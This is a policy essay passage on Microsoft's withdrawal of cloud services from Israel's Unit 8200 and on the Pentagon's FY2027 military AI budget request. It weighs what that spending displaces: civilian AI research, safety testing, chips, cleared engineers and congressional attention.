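Microsoft showed that a company can refuse to serve a foreign intelligence agency, even during a war. Lawfare describes this as a new practical power to regulate state surveillance, and says it brings new responsibilities. Smith made the narrower claim that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and decides what to sell like any other company. That is true, but few companies' sales decisions affect whether a state can store a whole population's phone calls.

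The Pentagon's argument that limits should come from officials whom voters can remove is weaker here. Most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so they cannot object to the surveillance that way. An outside company may be one of the few institutions that can act on their behalf. Israelis could reply that Microsoft's customers and employees do not answer to the people whom Unit 8200 protects from attacks, and that the company acted without knowing what was in the archive.

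A fair way to contest a cutoff would help both suppliers and militaries. Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that the disabled services complied with its terms. Israel Democracy Institute researchers want cloud contracts to include a formal right of appeal. They also want independent Israeli infrastructure and more attention to human rights in Israel's security policy. An appeal would have to be fast to be useful in a war, but even a few days would let a hospital or an air-defence unit explain how losing the service would affect it.

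Arguments for building independent systems followed within days. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) discussed the cut under the heading "The Spartan model", meaning national self-reliance, and said it exposed how much the military depended on foreign technology companies. So far, though, the reported response has mostly been to switch to other American suppliers, which was easier than building a national cloud. This suggests that one company's refusal has little effect when a competitor will take the work.

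Cost may not be the main obstacle to independence. A source familiar with the Unit 8200 project told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. If so, the unit could have afforded to store the calls itself, and chose Azure because it was convenient and its commander believed in the cloud. Few countries could pay to train a frontier model, but a surveillance agency needs good transcription and search more than it needs one, and open models can already do much of that work.

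A state that builds its own systems also avoids relying on a foreign company that might object to their use. Israel had already done this with its most consequential software. Microsoft could withdraw storage and AI services from Unit 8200, but no foreign supplier could withdraw Lavender and The Gospel, because they belonged to the Israeli military.

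## What military AI spending displaces

In spring 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. Critics say this money, and the chips, engineers and political attention that go with it, would do more good elsewhere. Judging that claim requires asking what would have happened to each of these resources without the military spending.

### The request

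The $58.5 billion figure comes from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. The largest part is for a network of government-owned supercomputers, which officials describe as a way to "win the AI arms race". The total also includes Maven, GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's data platform. MeriTalk describes the sum as covering both AI and joint command and control, so some of it is for fairly ordinary command software.

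The Pentagon also requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides into four parts.

| Line | Request | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against them, logistics and training |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Large computing centres and container-sized computers for use in the field |
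| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Extra money for the projects in Hegseth's January strategy |

The two totals overlap because both include the $46 billion for infrastructure. If all three AI lines in the table are included in the $58.5 billion, AI and the drone programme together come to about $112 billion, or just under 8 per cent of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

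Much of the drone money isn't for AI. It includes $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of containers, and $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, which an army without AI would also need. The software that lets drones work together gets $4.5 billion.

The request would raise funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

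### What Congress has approved

By December 3, 2026, Congress had not passed a defence budget for fiscal 2027. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, mostly at fiscal 2026 levels (Heckman 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). Under a stopgap, the Pentagon can't start new programmes unless Congress makes an exception (CSIS, *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*). The sovereign AI infrastructure line is new, with no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026 (Defence Blog, *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*), so it has probably received nothing so far.

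The administration put nearly all of the AI and drone money into a separate $350 billion request. It wanted Congress to pass this through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. In spring, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said he was "quite hopeful" that this would happen in November, Breaking Defense reported. The House's own plan in July included only $60 billion for defence. Congress did not pass the request in November, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

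The regular spending bills, neither of which is law, would provide much less. A House committee approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group in June, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority proposed an additional $3 billion for the group, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. That $3 billion is less than 6 per cent of what the administration wanted for drones.

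The White House has also asked for exceptions in case the stopgap runs until March 31. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, mentions exceptions for submarines, munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile shield, but none for an AI programme, though it does not give the full list. Still, if officials believed that a few months' delay could lose an arms race, one would expect the supercomputers to be near the top of that list.

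Most of the requested money has therefore displaced nothing yet, because the government hasn't spent it.

### Civilian research and safety testing

Fiscal 2026 is a fairer basis for comparing military and civilian AI spending than the 2027 request, since much of that request would pay for several years of work and Congress may never approve it. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested about $13.5 billion for AI and autonomy. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computer science, requested about $655 million for AI. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

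The Pentagon's figure is about 21 times the science foundation's and 1,350 times the testing centre's. These ratios exaggerate the difference in research spending, because most of the Pentagon's money was for drones and other vehicles, and other civilian agencies also fund AI research. Some military money also pays for safety work. The 2027 request includes tools to evaluate the Pentagon's AI while it is in use, though the overview gives no separate sum for them.

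Even so, the budget for safety testing is very small by comparison. One per cent of $13.5 billion is $135 million, more than 13 times what Congress allowed the centre. Moving that sum to the centre would have little effect on most of the Pentagon and could greatly improve the government's ability to test frontier models, if the centre could find people to hire.

### Eisenhower's bomber

President Dwight Eisenhower made the classic argument about what military spending displaces in his "Chance for Peace" speech of April 16, 1953. He called every gun and warship "a theft from those who hunger and are not fed". He said that one heavy bomber cost as much as a modern brick school in more than 30 cities, or two fully equipped hospitals. He added that a world in arms was spending "the genius of its scientists" as well as money.

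Eisenhower, a former general, wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to accept arms limits with inspections, and he offered to put much of the savings into a fund for aid and reconstruction. He argued that an agreement could reduce what both sides spent on their rivalry.

Modern critics of military spending often measure what it displaces by counting jobs. The economist Heidi Peltier, working with Brown University's Costs of War project, estimated in 2019 that $1 million supported about 7 jobs in the military sector, 14 in health care and 19 in primary and secondary schools. Schools spend most of their money on wages, while the Pentagon buys a lot of expensive equipment. Data centres would probably support fewer jobs per dollar than the military average, since so much of their cost is chips.

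The Pentagon also uses jobs as an argument, claiming in its budget slides that $756.8 billion of investment in weapons and other capabilities will create "hundreds of thousands of jobs". Even a million jobs would be only about 1.3 per $1 million. The Pentagon may be counting only additional jobs, while Peltier counts all the jobs that the spending supports, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

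Jobs per dollar is a weak argument for either side. A government could support more jobs by paying each worker less, or by giving builders shovels instead of excavators. When unemployment is low, many of the people it hires would have had jobs anyway. Comparing what the workers produce is more useful. The work of twenty teachers may well be worth more than that of seven people building a data centre, but that depends on the value of the teaching and the computing.

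### Would the money have gone to schools?

Eisenhower's comparison shows what the money for a bomber could have bought. What the bomber actually displaced depends on what Congress would otherwise have done with that money. It might have built schools, bought a different bomber, or borrowed less.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* suggests that money spent on military AI would often otherwise go to other weapons. The committee added about $92 billion to priorities such as munitions and drones, but its total is within $26 million of the amount requested, so it must have found roughly the same amount elsewhere in the bill. It did this partly by paying for some warships in instalments, which leaves some of the cost to later budgets.

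Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon might have to make similar "tradeoffs" without reconciliation funds, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. These could include favouring cheap autonomous weapons over more "exquisite" ones. In that case, drone spending would displace part of a fighter programme and leave school funding unchanged.

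The money could also go to munitions. The administration requested $47 billion for them through reconciliation, almost the same as the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, and the Senate committee wrote that the operations of 2026 had exposed how shallow American stocks were. The request prices the Army's Patriot interceptors at about $4.3 million each, so $46 billion would in theory buy more than 10,000. But the Pentagon planned to order only about 1,600 for the Army and Navy, and factories couldn't suddenly make several times as many, so extra money would help much less than that figure suggests.

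There is also evidence of a trade-off with civilian spending. On April 1 President Trump said, "We're fighting wars. We can't take care of daycare", according to a fact sheet from House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In an ordinary budget, the Senate's 60-vote threshold usually forces the parties to bargain, so more money for defence can bring more money for civilian programmes. CSIS cites White House budget documents showing that the administration chose reconciliation partly to avoid such matching increases. The critics' case is therefore stronger against the reconciliation request than against ordinary defence spending.

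But reconciliation would not necessarily have taken the money from today's schools either. Some Republicans objected that the plan had too few offsetting cuts. Without them, the government would borrow the money and future taxpayers would pay for it.

Whether cancelling a military AI programme does more good than keeping it depends on where the freed money would go. Suppose a dollar does $5 worth of good in AI safety research, $1.50 in military AI and $1 in every other likely use. If Congress would put only 2 cents of each freed dollar into safety research, the expected value of cancelling the programme is 0.02 × $5 + 0.98 × $1 = $1.08 per dollar, which is less than the $1.50 from keeping it. Cancelling is better only if more than 12.5 cents of each freed dollar would go to safety research.

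This reasoning can excuse almost any spending if applied too readily. If everyone leaves schools out of the comparison because Congress was not going to fund them, Congress has less reason to consider funding them. A Pentagon official with a fixed budget is right to compare drones with missiles, but voters and legislators decide the size of that budget and can compare drones with schools. Eisenhower was speaking to people who could change what was politically possible.

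### A small cost to Anthropic

How much a military contract displaces also depends on the size of the contractor, and a company as large as Anthropic doesn't have to give up much to fulfil one like its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. That agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. This was about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of some $9 billion at the end of 2025, and about 0.15 per cent of the $65 billion it had reportedly reached by July 2026.

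The military's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each have a ceiling of $200 million, 20 times what Congress allowed the government's AI testing centre in fiscal 2026. The four ceilings total $800 million, more than the National Science Foundation requested for AI that year. Actual spending may be far lower, as it was in the early months of OpenAI's agreement.

A company can also lose staff over a military contract. Alex Turner, who researched AI safety at Google DeepMind, left over Google's classified deal. If a few people like him leave, the loss to Google's safety research could matter more than the hours its engineers spend on the contract.

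### Computing power

A chip that is analysing drone video can't train a medical model at the same time. If half of the $46 billion went on AI chips at $40,000 each, the Pentagon would get 575,000 of them. One per cent of those would give 50 university laboratories 115 chips each.

If the Pentagon did not buy the chips, the maker would probably sell most of them to a large technology company. University laboratories could still lose out, because when factories can't make more chips quickly, another large buyer pushes up the price and the customers with the least money drop out first. Over several years, the extra demand might lead manufacturers to expand, which would reduce this effect.

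The Pentagon argues that it wastes computing power because its offices buy separate clusters of chips that don't work together. Shared infrastructure could keep more of the chips busy. But classified computers are still likely to sit idle more often than commercial ones, because outside users such as universities can't borrow them when military demand is low. The plan to use commercial capacity during periods of high demand would help, because other customers can use those chips when the military doesn't need them.

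### Skilled people

People with both AI expertise and a security clearance are probably the scarcest of the four resources. Suppose an AI company has 40 such engineers and assigns 20 of them to a military contract that brings in 0.3 per cent of its revenue. Those 20 could otherwise have helped an intelligence agency test a model for dangerous capabilities, or helped protect the company's own models from foreign spies.

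The government can't hire qualified staff quickly even with more money, because vetting takes time and it competes with some of the best-paying employers in the world. That makes recent staff cuts hard to understand. The Pentagon halved its independent testing office and cut most of the specialists who assess the risk to civilians, while asking for $4.3 billion to prepare people and units to operate autonomous systems. The cuts saved little relative to a $1.45 trillion budget, and rebuilding those teams will take longer than cutting them did.

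Military work does not necessarily take people away from safety work. A safety researcher with a clearance who finds a dangerous fault in a targeting tool may do more good than they would by working on a chatbot. The loss to safety work is greatest when such people stop testing models and start installing them to fulfil a contract.

### Political attention

Congress has only a few weeks left this year, and a request to overhaul air traffic control must compete with defence legislation for that time. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on December 3 the Senate majority leader began preparing a single package for the stopgap funding bill and the annual defence bill. Negotiators were discussing a limit on money for offensive operations against Iran in return for new munitions funding. *The Topline* (Steptoe, 2026) reports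 that the transportation secretary requested $50.1 billion for the air traffic control overhaul after a nationwide halt to flights in November.

The war and the size of the defence budget take up most of the attention Congress could give to AI safety, and AI spending is only a small part of that dispute. Military AI may even help Congress deal with AI safety, because the defence bill passes almost every year and legislators attach other proposals to it. The Senate's proposed rules on human control of weapons and on reporting AI failures are more likely to pass in that bill than alone. But a bill about the military does little to settle how companies should test the models they sell to everyone else.

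Overseeing the money also takes attention. CSIS notes that about 70 per cent of the reconciliation request would go to accounts run by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office, with little public detail on how the office would spend it. That gives Hegseth flexibility but makes it harder for Congress to find out what it is giving up to fund the request.

### What the spending might bring back

Defence research can attract private money as well as displace it. The best evidence comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025), which compares private research spending with earlier government funding, both across industries in the OECD group of mostly rich countries and across firms in France. Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, so the study uses changes in defence research that can be predicted from broader military spending.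 A country that raises its defence budget after a terrorist attack, for example, usually does so for reasons unrelated to the commercial prospects of its aircraft makers.

Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by 5 to 6 per cent. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, reported a figure of 4.3 per cent when the study first appeared as a working paper. The additional private research also raised productivity, and some of the benefit reached the same industry in other countries.

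The effect in dollars depends on how much private research there already is. In an industry with $100 million of government research and $200 million of private research, a 10 per cent increase in government funding costs $10 million. If private research rises by 5.5 per cent in response, that adds $11 million of private money. With only $20 million of private research, the same increase would add $1.1 million.

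The study measured changes of a more normal size, so its results can't be safely extrapolated to a budget that grows 240-fold, even though the large amount of private AI research might suggest a very large return. Much of the 2027 request also isn't research in the usual sense. The administration requested the autonomous warfare money as research and development, but $16.9 billion of it is for buying uncrewed systems and encouraging their production. The study doesn't show that buying a finished drone would lead its maker to invest more, though it may.

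The finding also doesn't justify preferring military research to civilian research. Moretti and colleagues used defence spending mainly to isolate the effect of government funding, and civilian grants may attract private money just as well. Defence has an advantage only if Congress won't fund the research outside the defence budget.

Supporters of military AI spending can point to civilian spin-offs such as GPS and the Pentagon network that became the basis of the internet, but the Pentagon funded that research before a commercial market existed. Civilians can already buy frontier AI, so they have less to gain when the military buys it. Spin-offs are more likely from work that companies have little reason to do themselves, such as making AI reliable when someone is jamming its sensors.

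The strongest argument for the spending is deterrence. The Senate committee cites growing cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and notes that even its record budget would be 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. Budgets don't show the savings from preventing a war, which can be large. If a war with China would cost the United States $2 trillion, spending $58.5 billion on AI would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that war by about 3 percentage points.

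No one can measure so small a change, and the spending could also have the opposite effect if it leads a rival to rush or makes a president more confident. Hegseth told senators on July 21 that the war with Iran had already cost $37.5 billion, almost two-thirds of the AI request. If better software made another war like that more likely, the cost of that war would belong in the calculation too.
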